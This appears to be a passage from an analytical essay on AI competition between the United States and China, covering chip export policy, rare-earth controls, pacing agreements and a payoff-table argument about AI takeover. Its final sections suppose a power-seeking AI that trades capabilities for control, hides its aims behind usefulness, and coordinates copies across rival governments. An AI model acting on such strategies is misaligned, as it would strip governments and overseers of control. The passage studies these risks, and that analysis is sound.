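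The leader's own export policy has been inconsistent. In April 2025 the American government blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. That summer it allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%. These decisions make Davidson's doubt that the United States would give up profitable sales to protect its lead look reasonable.

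China has shown that a follower can restrict supplies too. In October 2025 it announced strict controls on exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, later that month, China suspended the controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its own restrictions to many more Chinese companies. China's controls were a mild form of the "denial" in Sytsma's simulations, and they worked while the two economies were still fairly close in size.

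Developers have also discussed pacing, an agreement to limit how quickly AI capabilities grow. This would require a measure of capability that everyone accepts. Pretraining loss would be a poor choice, because the companies' published figures can't be compared and loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning.

A company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Suppose two companies are level and normally improve by 14 points a year. If one works at half speed for a year, it ends up seven points behind, or six months of normal progress. Each company therefore wants proof that the other is slowing down too. Antitrust law could make a joint slowdown harder, since an agreement among competitors to delay better products may be illegal unless the government approves it.

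### Would people unite against AI systems that help them?

An AI system that wanted power might not have to defeat everyone at once, because it could offer each side in a conflict something useful against the other, as Qin did with Chu. Suppose two rival countries can each give such a system more control in return for better weapons and faster growth. The table shows how much each country would gain or lose.

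| | Country B refuses | Country B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Country A refuses | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: +3 |
| Country A accepts | A: +3, B: −3 | A: −1, B: −1 |

Each country does better by accepting, whatever the other does. But if both accept, they are worse off than if both had refused, because neither gains on the other and both have given up some control. They could avoid this outcome if each could check what the other was doing and punish it for accepting.

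Governments may also fear each other more than they fear the AI system. Waltz quotes a European diplomat who could accept American leadership in Europe but not leadership by another European country. In the same way, each of two rival governments might rather depend on an AI system than let the other win.

Useful AI systems would also resemble Levy and Thompson's sea powers, which attract allies because they offer trade and don't seem to want anyone's land. The great European coalitions formed against rulers who were invading their neighbours. An AI system that cures diseases and gives good advice might never give countries such an obvious reason to unite, even if it were gradually gaining control. If it openly attacked people, rival countries would have a much stronger reason to cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against Hitler.

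AI systems with different goals would have trouble cooperating too, and some might side with people. Copies of one model might cooperate more easily. If the same model advised two rival governments, its copies could work together even while the governments distrusted each other.

AI systems run on computers that people own, which gives people an advantage that Qin's rivals lacked. A few governments and companies control most of the largest data centres, so they could shut down a dangerous system without persuading billions of users to give it up. But they would have to notice the danger while hospitals, armies and businesses could still manage without the system, and each would have to trust the others not to keep a copy running.
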